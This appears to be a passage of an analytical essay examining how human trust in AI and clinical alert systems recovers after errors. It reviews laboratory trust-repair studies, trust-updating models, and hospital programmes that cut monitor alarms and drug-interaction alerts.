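In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. After each answer, participants rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model. Trust dropped immediately after the error and recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings did. Some participants still described distrusting the model after the later correct answers.

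The ratings differ partly because the questions cover different things. A correct fourth answer is reliable whether or not the third was correct, but overall trust in the model should reflect both. The slow recovery of trust is more informative. Trust followed a logarithmic curve, rising quickly at first and then more and more slowly. On such a curve, going from 8 correct answers to 16 would add only as much trust as going from 1 to 2.

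Guo and Yang's model produces a similar slowdown. If a person starts with a = 8 and b = 2 and an error adds 5 to b, two correct answers raise trust to 0.83, an error then cuts it to 0.59, and 17 more correct answers bring it back to 0.79. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust permanently, but 17 answers are too few to distinguish permanent damage from slow recovery. Every participant also received some form of help, such as confidence scores, so the experiment can't show how trust recovers from correct answers alone.

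Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves made an AI unreliable for longer in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (2024). Three hundred people judged its identifications of shapes or animals in three phases of ten identifications each. The AI was right eight times in the first phase, twice in the second and eight times in the third. Average trust on a 7-point scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. Among participants who received no apology or other repair message before the third phase, trust recovered only partly when accuracy returned to 80%.

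That may be a reasonable response. By the end, the AI had been right in 18 of 30 cases (60%), down from 80% after the first phase. Someone who judged it on its whole record should trust it less than at the start. Only someone who concluded that the AI had permanently changed should trust it as much as before, and ten trials are weak evidence for that. The ratings also changed surprisingly little when accuracy dropped from 80% to 20%.

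Recovery was weakest in the experiments in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023). For each of 60 questions, participants saw a simulated AI's confidence in its answer, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

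Normally the AI was right 70% of the time and displayed more confidence when it was right (45% to 85%) than when it was wrong (20% to 55%). After ten normal questions, one group saw five that the AI got wrong while displaying a confidence of 70% to 100%. The remaining 45 questions were normal. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only normal questions, and correctly judged whether the AI was right 78% of the time instead of 89%. Correct answers displayed with low confidence did less harm.

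Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 84% |

None of the groups that saw confident errors narrowed the gap with the group that saw none, although the drop after a single error was small enough to be due to chance. Nine errors reduced bets no more than five did, and most of the reduction came from the first few errors.

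These results are weaker evidence against recovery than they look. In the main experiment, the AI still got about 14 of the last 45 questions wrong, so participants never saw a long run of correct answers, only confidence scores that were accurate again. They also bet on their own judgement of the AI, so someone certain that an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents. A low bet may mean that a person no longer felt able to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. The group with five errors later judged the answers almost as accurately as the group with none, but still bet 1.5 cents less. This suggests that skill in judging a system can return before the confidence to act on it, although accuracy varied too unevenly between groups for this one comparison to be strong evidence.

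### Early and late errors

Researchers disagree about whether early or late errors do more damage. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 participants assessed 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Their trust ratings fell after both early and late errors but soon recovered. Their reliance on the advice fell significantly only after an early error, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues conclude that people who have seen a system perform well become more tolerant of an occasional mistake.

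Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked 364 people to imagine working either as military operators looking for security risks or as social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. The AI either made no errors or made one false positive, which came on the first image, on the last or at a random point. Trust was lowest when the error came last, at 3.01 on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.11 when it came first. When the error came last, trust averaged 2.72 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was mild.

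Kahr and colleagues measured how trust changed after the error, whereas Freel and colleagues asked for one rating after the last image. By then, people with an early error had seen 13 correct classifications since, and people with a late error had seen none.

Guo and Yang's model shows how much this matters. Suppose two people each see 14 cases with one error. Both start with a = 8 and b = 2, and a failure adds 5 to b.

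| Trust | Error on the first case | Error on the last case |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the error | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Just after the error | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| After all 14 cases | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The early error causes the larger drop, as Kahr and colleagues found for reliance, because the person has seen fewer correct outputs before it. Both people still end with the same trust, because trust in this model depends only on the totals. In Lee and Moray's model, the late error would leave trust lower at the end, because its effect has had no time to fade. The findings of both experiments could therefore be correct for what each measured.

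Freel's evidence on timing is also weaker than the headline result. The overall difference between the first and last image was only 0.10 points. Among participants who saw an error, the effect of timing was barely significant (p = 0.047). The significant differences between individual groups were all in the military setting, and each was between a severe late error and either a mild error or none. Freel and colleagues list no significant difference between a severe late error and a severe early one. The experiment gives clearer evidence for an effect of severity than for an effect of timing.

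Other studies have found mixed results on whether early or late errors hurt trust more. In a student experiment presented by the Berlin University Alliance, people rated an AI as more trustworthy after an early error than after a late one, but the timing made no significant difference to how closely they followed its advice. Freel and colleagues cite one robot experiment in which a failure at the end of a task hurt trust most, and another in which severe errors at the beginning did.

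People may report less trust after a late error because they have seen too few correct outputs since, or because the error is still fresh in mind. These experiments can't separate the two explanations because time and correct outputs increased together. An experimenter could separate them by giving some participants an unrelated task after the error and others the same amount of time with correct outputs. If trust recovered equally in both groups, that would mean the correct outputs had not restored it. On a ward, if trust recovers as the memory of an error fades, nurses should respond more readily to a monitor after a week's leave, even if the monitor is no better. But they could also respond more readily because the break had reduced their desensitization to alarms, so this finding alone would not show that fading memory was the cause.

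For now, we can reasonably expect an early error to cause a larger immediate drop in trust than a later one, and any error to look worse if researchers ask about it straight away. A single rating at the end of a session can't show whether trust recovers.

### Trust can lag behind reliance

In Kahr's experiment, a late error reduced trust but had no significant effect on reliance. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies that may explain why. People in those studies used automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and otherwise worked by hand.

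Suppose the two people in the table above both have a confidence of 0.60 in their own judgement. The late error lowers trust from 0.91 to 0.75, still above 0.60, so that person keeps following the advice. The early error lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.53, so that person stops. After three correct outputs, trust is back to 0.61 and the person follows the advice again, although it takes 20 correct outputs for trust to return to 0.80. Under this rule, reliance can recover long before trust does, or stay the same when trust falls.

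The rule also implies that restoring trust sometimes doesn't change behavior. A specialist whose confidence in their own judgment is 0.85 and whose trust in the system was 0.80 before the error would not have followed it then, and won't follow it after trust fully recovers. This could be one reason radiologists who give too much weight to their own reading gain little from an accurate AI.

Lee found strong evidence that self-confidence played a role in how much operators used the three automatic controllers in the pasteurization plant. A time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's own bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use. Operators also checked a controller more often if they didn't trust it. An experiment that records only whether people follow advice would miss this extra checking, which is the kind of change that matters when studying whether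 people take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

Pareek and colleagues could observe reliance directly because some of their shapes and animals were unfamiliar. Participants judged the AI's identifications of these correctly only about half the time, so agreeing with the AI meant taking its word. The odds that they agreed were about 1.6 times as high if the AI had just identified a familiar shape or animal correctly. Reliance therefore shifted after a single visible success or failure, while the questionnaire after ten trials still showed incomplete recovery. People may answer a questionnaire based on the whole session but decide whether to rely on the AI in the next case based on the last one.

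Dhuliawala's bets are the main evidence that behaviour can stay depressed. A bet can change by as little as a cent, so it registers losses of confidence too small to make someone reject advice. Most clinical responses are closer to a yes-or-no choice, such as whether a nurse goes to the bedside. A small lasting loss of trust may have no visible effect if the clinician's trust is well above the level needed to act, but it could lead the clinician to ignore most alerts if trust is close to that level.

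### From one error to hundreds of false alarms

None of these papers reports testing clinicians, and most of the experiments were short. Dhuliawala's took an average of 6.7 minutes and Freel's about 14, while Guo and Yang's participants spent about an hour on 100 trials. At the alarm rate Drew and colleagues found in ICUs, a nurse with two beds would hear about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift. A nurse with years on the unit has far more experience than any participant, and in Guo and Yang's model this makes trust slow to rise or fall.

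Clinicians also know more about the task than participants in these experiments and are responsible for a real patient. These differences could shift the results in either direction. Knowing why a sensor fails could make a nurse more forgiving of it, but responsibility for a patient could make the nurse slower to trust it again. Even with the imaginary stakes of Freel's military scenario, some people who saw a severe error on the first image remained wary after 13 correct classifications.

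The same people's trust can recover in one task but not in another. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson, 2024), ten younger adults tried one robot that washed their legs and another that fed them. Both robots began to make mistakes after three good trials. Trust in the washing robot fell and then returned to its earlier level while the mistakes continued, but trust in the feeding robot stayed low. Nine older adults, who tried only the feeding robot, showed no significant change in trust. The samples were small, so these differences are only suggestive.

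A more basic problem is that the tools hospitals use almost never produce a long run of correct alerts. Even with the better screening tool from the worked example, whose alerts are true 48% of the time, the chance of 20 true alerts in a row is about one in three million. If 90% of alerts were true, the chance would be 12%. The experiments with a single error are therefore most relevant to a highly dependable tool that makes one conspicuous mistake, such as a diagnostic aid that misreads one scan, and have little relevance to a monitor whose last alarm was probably false.

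The two models make very different predictions about trust in a tool that improves after a long bad period. Suppose a clinician has seen 1,000 alerts from the old screening tool, 8% of them true, and gives successes and failures equal weight. In Guo and Yang's model, trust is then about 0.08. After another 1,000 alerts from the better tool, 48% of them true, it reaches only 0.28. Guo and Yang acknowledge this limitation of their model, which assumes that a system's reliability never changes. In a model like Lee and Moray's, with φ₁ at 0.8, the old alerts would have almost no influence after 20 or 30 new ones. Pareek's ten bad trials are too few to show which prediction is closer for someone who has used a poor tool for years.

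## Does response return in hospitals when alerts improve?

When a hospital improves an alerting system that clinicians have distrusted for years, Lee and Moray's model predicts a quick recovery, and Guo and Yang's predicts a very slow one. If false alarms make clinicians respond less, removing those alarms should make clinicians respond faster or more often to the ones that remain. Many hospitals have cut their alerts, but few have measured how staff then responded to the rest.

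### How hospitals cut alerts

The simplest way to reduce a monitor's alarms is to widen its limits. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of intensive care programmes, describes a US project that adjusted the settings for heart rate and breathing rate by 15% and cut nonactionable alarms by 43%. A monitor can also wait before it sounds, so that a brief dip in oxygen doesn't set it off. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, cite research in which a 15-second delay removed about half of the alarms and a 19-second delay about 70%. They also cite a programme in which nurses replaced patients' electrodes every day. Alarms per bed fell by 47% on one unit and 44% on another, while the number of high-priority alarms did not change.

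Fresh electrodes mainly prevent false alarms, while wider alarm limits mainly prevent alarms that are true but unimportant. If nurses respond less because they no longer trust the monitor, fresh electrodes should help more than wider limits. If they are just overloaded with alarms, either method should help.

In electronic records, staff can retire an alert or repair the rule that triggers it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 different pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because the patient's general problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient had come in for something else. Another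 prompted doctors to verify a patient's home medicines when they had only opened the list before the pharmacist finished with it. Some bad alerts are hard to retire because the hospital uses them to meet regulations.

Such repairs seem to be uncommon. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, staff who manage alerts acknowledged in interviews that they change or retire few existing ones. They also said that their organization counts an alert as successful if it works as designed, whether or not clinicians accept it.

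### Acceptance can rise when nobody's behaviour changes

A hospital that tracks acceptance can still mistake a change in its alerts for recovered trust. Clinicians accept few of the worst alerts, so deleting those raises the overall acceptance rate even if clinicians respond to the remaining alerts as they did before.

The Mayo Clinic figures show how large the effect can be. Clinicians there overrode about 95% of alerts of the 11 worst kinds and about 75% of the others. Suppose a hospital with these rates shows 1,200 alerts, 520 of them of the worst kinds, and then deletes those kinds.

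| | Alerts shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst alerts, before the clean-up | 520 | 26 | 5% |
| Other alerts, before the clean-up | 680 | 170 | 25% |
| All alerts, before the clean-up | 1,200 | 196 | 16% |
| After the clean-up, if behaviour stays the same | 680 | 170 | 25% |
| After the clean-up, if clinicians respond more | 680 | 238 | 35% |

Acceptance rises from 16% to 25% although no clinician treats any alert differently, and clinicians act on 26 fewer alerts than before. To detect recovery, the hospital would have to compare acceptance of the same 680 alerts before and after the clean-up. If it rose from 25% to 35%, clinicians would have changed how they respond.

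Response times have the same problem. If nurses have always hurried to serious alarms and ignored trivial ones, their average response time will improve as soon as the trivial ones disappear.

### Bedside monitors

One of the best-documented alarm programmes did not improve nurses' attitudes. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes the programme, which took place in a 20-bed transplant and cardiac ICU in the southwestern United States. The team changed 17 monitor settings. It switched off ten kinds of alarm, made the monitors average oxygen readings over ten seconds, lowered the volume of moderate alarms and raised that of the most serious ones. Educators then retrained every nurse on the monitors. Alarms fell by about a third, from 88 per patient per day in the ten weeks before the change to 59 in the ten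 weeks after.

Of the unit's 39 nurses, 24 completed a survey both before and after the change. No more than six nurses changed their answer to any of the 22 statements about alarms, and the researchers had decided in advance that changes by fewer than eight nurses would not be meaningful. Almost all the nurses still agreed that nuisance alarms were frequent and reduced their trust.

A possible reason is that nearly all of the reduction came from rhythm alarms that the team had switched off, such as those for pairs of extra heartbeats. Alarms from the arterial blood pressure line, which were the most common, fell only from 38 to 34 per patient per day. Oxygen alarms did not fall, despite the averaging. These two kinds made up about half of all alarms before the change and about three-quarters after it. Nurses who distrusted the blood pressure and oxygen alarms therefore had little reason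 to trust them more.

The timing was also poor for a test of recovery. The unit had moved to a new building and received new monitors two and a half months before the change, and the second survey went out soon after the nurses had about two weeks of training. Sowan and colleagues measured attitudes, not response times, so the nurses may have started responding faster without noticing, although nothing in the survey suggests they did.

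Nurses reported improvements after a much smaller reduction in alarms. In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) studied software that prompts nurses to reconsider a patient's alarm limits after they repeatedly silence the same alarm. In a 56-bed medical ICU, the targeted alarms fell by only 4.7%, but fewer nurses reported that someone had ignored an important alarm, and nurses reported spending less time on nonactionable alarms.

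Nurses on this unit may have valued the control the software gave them more than the slightly quieter ward. But the surveys were anonymous and voluntary, so different nurses may have answered the second time. Some of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the software. Together, the two ICU projects suggest that the number of alarms is a poor predictor of what nurses think of them.

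Yousefinya and colleagues watched nurses in an Iranian ICU for 100 hours, trained them to replace electrodes and adjust alarm limits, and watched for another 100 hours starting two weeks later. False alarms fell from 552 to 255. The share of alarms that nurses answered rose from 43% to 62%, and the share that received an effective response rose from 39% to 47%.

The cry-wolf explanation predicts this increase, but part of it came from nurses taking over from nursing assistants and other staff, who had answered many alarms in the first period. The share of alarms that anyone answered rose less, from 57% to 66%. True alarms (including a few technical ones) also rose, from 142 to 267, or from a fifth of all alarms to half. If staff had answered every true alarm and 46% of the false ones in both periods, they would have answered 57% of all alarms in the first and 74% in the second. The larger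 share of true alarms could therefore explain the whole increase in alarms answered, with no change in staff behaviour.

Effective responses fell slightly, from 270 to 245, while true alarms nearly doubled. If the nurses had become more responsive to real problems, we would expect effective responses to rise. The study also had no control group, and two of the researchers made the observations themselves, so they knew which period they were watching.

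A randomized trial would avoid several of these problems, but the one large trial did not reduce alarms enough to test recovery. In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2018), staff on four of eight units at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia used their daily safety meeting to review the patients whose monitors had sounded most and adjust those monitors' settings. Patients discussed in the meetings had 97 fewer alarms per day than patients who were not. But each unit discussed fewer than one patient a day on average, and the units as a whole had only two fewer alarms per patient per day than the control units, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also did not measure nurses' responses.

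The most direct evidence on speed is still the project that Medical Xpress reported, in which far fewer alarms did not bring faster responses. False alarms were therefore probably not the main thing slowing nurses down. The result is consistent with the Philadelphia videos, where nurses with several patients responded more slowly, because reducing alarms doesn't reduce the number of patients. Those nurses did respond faster after an alarm that had needed intervention, so they seem to adjust to what they learn about a patient even if they don't adjust to the unit's total number of alarms.

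### Drug alerts

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after the change. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Acceptance, which meant erasing the order, rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

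These percentages do not show that prescribers erased fewer orders after an alert in the second period (about 2,900) than in the first (about 3,300), although they placed slightly more orders in the second.

One pop-up window could contain several alerts, so the researchers separately analysed orders with only one.

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
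| Duplicate order | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |
| Earlier adverse reaction | 23 of 104 (22.1%) | 56 of 208 (26.9%) |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the software had not recorded which of the earlier alerts were severe. If prescribers had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, the average before the change would still have been 2.1%. A difference that small between the two kinds is plausible, so the increase is not evidence of recovery.

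The other alerts are a better test, because the hospital did not change them. If prescribers had been ignoring alerts because there were too many, they should have accepted a larger share of these once the total fell. They accepted the same share of duplicate alerts and a slightly smaller share of allergy alerts. They accepted a larger share of adverse reaction alerts, but that increase could be due to chance.

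The two sets of orders compared differ somewhat, because some that triggered only a duplicate or allergy alert in the second period would also have triggered an intermediate interaction alert in the first. But the result still counts against overload and general desensitization as the main reasons for overrides at this hospital.

This finding is weaker evidence against distrust. The duplicate alerts were still poor, appearing even for drugs that doctors commonly reorder several times a day. A prescriber who trusted each type of alert separately, which Lee and See call specific trust, would keep ignoring the duplicate alerts however much the interaction alerts improved. The interaction alerts also looked the same as before. Prescribers learned of the change from an email, and they had to click a "Details" button to see how severe an interaction was.

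Five months may also be too short. Prescribers saw an average of only about five severe interaction alerts each in the second period, not counting those that appeared alongside other alerts. In Lee and Moray's model with φ₁ at 0.8, about a third of the lost trust would still be missing after five alerts, even if all of them were justified. In Guo and Yang's model, five alerts would make almost no difference to someone who had already seen hundreds of bad ones.

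A longer clean-up had no better result. *Decision Support Alerts for Medication Ordering* (Del Beccaro, Villanueva and colleagues, 2010) describes how staff adjusted drug alert rules between April 2006 and October 2008. The share of orders that triggered a dose alert fell from 23.9% to 7.4%, and the share that triggered an interaction alert from 13.5% to 4.8%. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, acceptance did not change in this project or in another clean-up published in 2017. This is surprising, because deleting poor alerts should raise the acceptance rate even if trust does not recover. Perhaps prescribers had been accepting the deleted alerts as often as the others, or they began to accept the remaining ones less often.

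### A programme in which acceptance rose sharply

Acceptance rose far more in a university hospital that rebuilt its drug interaction alerts instead of only removing some. *Pilot evaluation of an optimized context-specific drug-drug interaction alerting system* compares departments that kept the old system with others that received the new one. Acceptance in the latter rose from 2.2% in the seven months before the change to 52.4% in the seven months after. In the control departments it was 2.5% in the later period, so a general change in the hospital can't explain the increase.

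Doctors probably accepted some alerts that they would have overridden in the old system, since a change in the mix of alerts is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Out of 1,000 old alerts, doctors accepted 22. For those 22 to make up 52.4% of the total, the new system would have to show only 42 alerts, removing about 96% of the old ones without losing any that doctors would have accepted.

Clinicians may have accepted more alerts without regaining trust in the old kind. The hospital changed the severity ratings, took account of each patient's condition, redesigned the alert window and added a system for following up on alerts, all at once. Any of these changes could raise acceptance. The advice can also become easier to follow. In *Evaluation of Context-Specific Alerts for Potassium-Increasing Drug-Drug Interactions*, for instance, some drug combinations that had always triggered a warning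 of absolute contraindication could instead trigger advice to monitor the patient's potassium. A doctor can accept that advice and keep the prescription.

The pilot shows that doctors can become responsive again after years of nearly useless alerts. Within seven months, doctors in departments that had been overriding 98% of interaction alerts accepted about half of the new ones. Guo and Yang's model can account for this if doctors treat a visibly different alert as a new system and start a new tally, but not easily if they think it comes from the same system. At Bayview, by contrast, the improved alerts looked just like the old ones.

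Doctors may also respond to better alerts when the advice comes from a colleague. In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, pharmacists reviewed the software's alerts and passed on advice only when they thought it necessary. After the software began to take drug doses into account, the pharmacists considered 32.0% of alerts relevant, up from 28.5%, and doctors accepted 72.2% of the pharmacists' advice, up from 61.5%. The doctors were probably judging the pharmacists more than the software, and the pharmacists may have become more persuasive with practice.

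### Patient outcomes and warranted response

Few programmes show whether patients benefited. *Post-implementation optimization of medication alerts in hospital computerized provider order entry systems*, a review of efforts to improve these alerts, found that such efforts can help clinicians. It also found that studies report less well on patient care and on how the number of alerts affects fatigue.

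Northern Light Health's *Reducing Medication Errors by Revamping mCDS Alerting* (2023) reports that the health system cut nuisance drug alerts by 63% and that medication errors fell by 38%. But the health system also added alerts for drugs that the software had not previously monitored. Errors could have fallen because prescribers paid more attention to the remaining alerts, because the added alerts caught more mistakes, or both. The organization also wrote this case study about itself for an industry award. Del Beccaro and colleagues found no increase in reported medication errors after their clean-up, which is some evidence that removing alerts was safe, although staff reported errors voluntarily and may have missed many.

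Even after a hospital cuts back its alerts, clinicians may be right to accept few of them. Erlangen University Hospital in Germany switched off 12 of the 19 checks in its prescribing software before installing it, and set three more to appear only on request. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) examined the 1,799 alerts that the software then generated for 160 patients in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*. Pharmacists reviewed the 647 alerts that were severe or concerned duplicate prescriptions, and judged only 105 (16%) both correct and relevant to the patient. Many of the others were correct in general but did not apply to that patient, such as a warning about high potassium for someone whose potassium was normal.

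A doctor at Erlangen who acted on about one in six of these alerts could be responding exactly as often as the alerts warrant. At Bayview, nobody assessed how many of the severe alerts were worth accepting, so we can't tell whether the 3.9% acceptance rate was far too low or nearly right. The hospital may have failed to restore trust, or its alerts may not have merited more.

### How a hospital could test recovery

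Most of these programmes compared one period before a change with one period after it, so they can't show how quickly behaviour changed. A monthly acceptance rate for the same alerts would be more useful. Removing poor alerts changes the mix and raises acceptance the same day, while recovery through experience should build up as clinicians see more good alerts.

Hospitals can also test changes to alerts with randomized trials. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* describes a five-week trial that randomly assigned patients to one of two wordings of a flu vaccine alert. The new wording made a negligible difference to how often the alert appeared, and the team then examined the rules that triggered it. To test recovery, a hospital would need to randomize clinicians instead of patients, because a doctor who sees both the old and improved alerts can't form a separate opinion of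 each. It could hide the worst alerts from half of its prescribers for a year, then compare how the two halves respond to the alerts everyone still sees.

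## Can clinicians tell from experience that a tool has become reliable?

Clinicians can respond to an improvement only if they notice it. In the trust-updating models, a person learns after every output whether it was right, as participants did in most of the laboratory experiments. Clinicians in hospitals rarely get this feedback. If they ignore an alert, they often never find out whether it was true, and they have little reason to notice when a tool is right not to alert. When they act on a true alert in time, the emergency may never happen, so the alert looks false.

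### Ignoring alerts hides the improvement

Suppose a hospital replaces the old screening tool from the worked example with the better one and doesn't tell the nurses. The old tool's alerts are true 8% of the time, and the new tool's alerts are true 48% of the time. If a nurse checks five alerts, the chance that all five are false is about 65% with the old tool and about 4% with the new one.

| Alerts checked | Chance that all are false, old tool | Chance that all are false, new tool | Alerts received by then, if the nurse checks 8% |
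|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 52% | 13 |
| 3 | 77% | 14% | 38 |
| 5 | 65% | 4% | 63 |
| 10 | 42% | 0.2% | 125 |

A clinician can learn quite a lot about whether the tool has improved by checking five alerts. At least two of the five would be true 78% of the time with the new tool, compared with 6% of the time with the old one.

Selective checking is a much bigger obstacle for rare alerts than for bedside alarms. A nurse who checks only 8% of alerts, the share that used to be true, needs about 60 alerts to make five checks. An ICU nurse with two beds hears that many alarms in about four hours. But prescribers at Bayview each saw only about five severe interaction alerts in five months, and at that rate 60 alerts would take five years.

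Someone who ignores every alert never checks whether any of them are correct. Being able to verify alarms seems to make people less likely to answer all of them or none. Manzey and colleagues cite a review by Bliss in which up to 52% of participants did one or the other when they couldn't verify alarms, compared with at most 12% when they could.

The example also assumes that the nurse checks alerts at random. A nurse who checks an alert only when the patient already looks unwell may find that most of those alerts are true with either tool. These checks help the patients, but the nurse learns little from them about whether the tool has improved.

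In a related bias called the hot stove effect, people avoid options that have turned out badly, so they tend to correct beliefs that are too favourable but not beliefs that are too unfavourable. Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if people keep trying the disliked option, but less often. In one example, a learner tries an option whose payoffs average zero in the long run. If the first two results average more than zero, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The learner's final average is below zero about 59% of the time.

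This happens because later results dilute a good start more than a bad one. A first average of +1 is expected to fall to about 0.17 after ten more results, while a first average of −1 is expected to rise only to about −0.67 after one more. Similarly, a nurse who happens to check a few false alerts soon after the upgrade may check fewer afterwards, so later results take longer to offset the bad start. The bias fades as results accumulate, which again takes longest for rare alerts.

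An experiment on trust between people suggests that hospitals could help clinicians judge a tool's reliability by telling them what happened after the alerts they ignored. In *Why So Cynical?*, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game with money at stake. They greatly underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Participants who learned how every stranger would have behaved, including those they hadn't trusted, were less cynical than participants who learned this only about the strangers they trusted, or not at all.

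### Nobody notices a correct silence

The new screening tool finds as many cases as the old one but gives 89 fewer false alerts per 1,000 patients, so the whole improvement consists of alerts that no longer appear. Of every 1,000 patients, 981 get no alert from the new tool. That result is correct for 980 of them, but nothing prompts clinicians to think about those 980 correct results.

Nurses may well notice fewer alerts, but raising the old tool's threshold would also reduce them. With a higher threshold, the old tool might give 10 false alerts per 1,000 patients, about as few as the new tool, but find only five of the ten cases. A third of its alerts would then be true, which is hard to tell from the new tool's 48% without checking dozens of alerts. More importantly, it would miss five patients instead of one, and staff could discover this only by following up nearly 1,000 patients who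 triggered no alert.

### A true alert can look false after treatment

*When Success Is Not Enough* explains that to judge whether a treatment works, people need to compare how often symptoms appear with it and without it. Judging a warning that leads to treatment requires a similar comparison, but the clinician sees only what happened with treatment. If a patient stays well after a sepsis warning and antibiotics, the antibiotics may have stopped an infection, or the patient may never have been in danger.

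If clinicians treat every patient the screening tool flags, treatment prevents visible deterioration in three-quarters of the patients who have the condition, and clinicians count an alert as true only if the patient deteriorates, then alerts from the old tool would seem true 2% of the time and alerts from the new one 12% of the time. The chance that five alerts in a row seem false would be 90% with the old tool and 53% with the new one, so clinicians could no longer learn much from five checks. They would need about 25 to get as clear an answer as before. More effective treatment would make both tools look even worse.

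Clinicians can check a bedside monitor's alarm more easily than a prediction, because a nurse can usually see the low oxygen reading before treating the patient. A doctor who changes a prescription after an interaction alert will never know whether the original drugs would have harmed the patient. Clinicians who ignore a true sepsis warning may get clearer evidence, because the patient gets worse, but only if they hear about it.

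### Physicians who saw every outcome

Feedback on every patient may still not be enough. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI had classified patients wrongly. They recruited people online who said they worked as doctors, and analysed data from 105 in one experiment (with an average of 13 years of experience) and 118 in another (with an average of 11).

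Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels did not predict recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

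At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| Experiment and label | Share treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
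| Effective drug, less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and thought the drug worked better for them. In the second, they also thought a useless drug worked. After the last patient in the first experiment, physicians rated the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 on average, closer to "somewhat reliable" than to neutral.

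The physicians' own choices skewed what they saw. The average treatment rates imply roughly the following numbers of patients.

| Experiment and label | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, highly sensitive | 19 of 27 | 1 of 3 |
| Effective drug, less sensitive | 12 of 17 | 3 of 13 |
| Useless drug, highly sensitive | 16 of 23 | 5 of 7 |
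| Useless drug, less sensitive | 8 of 11 | 13 of 19 |

With the effective drug, about two-thirds of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with about half of the others, because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug. A physician who remembered only how many patients in each group recovered would have concluded that the AI was right. With the useless drug, recoveries were equally common in both groups, but physicians saw about twice as many treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group. They also left only about seven patients in that group untreated, a small sample for discovering that the drug did nothing.

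Yet the table also shows that the labels were wrong, because about 70% of treated patients recovered in every row. To notice this, a physician had to track proportions instead of counts. The ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are close to 70, so physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened without treatment. That can't explain why they gave lower ratings for the "less sensitive" patients, who recovered just as often when treated.

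Physicians who treated more of the "less sensitive" patients also rated the drug higher for them, with a correlation of 0.40 for the effective drug and 0.57 for the useless one. Treating more patients may have raised their opinion of the drug, or a higher opinion may have led them to treat more patients.

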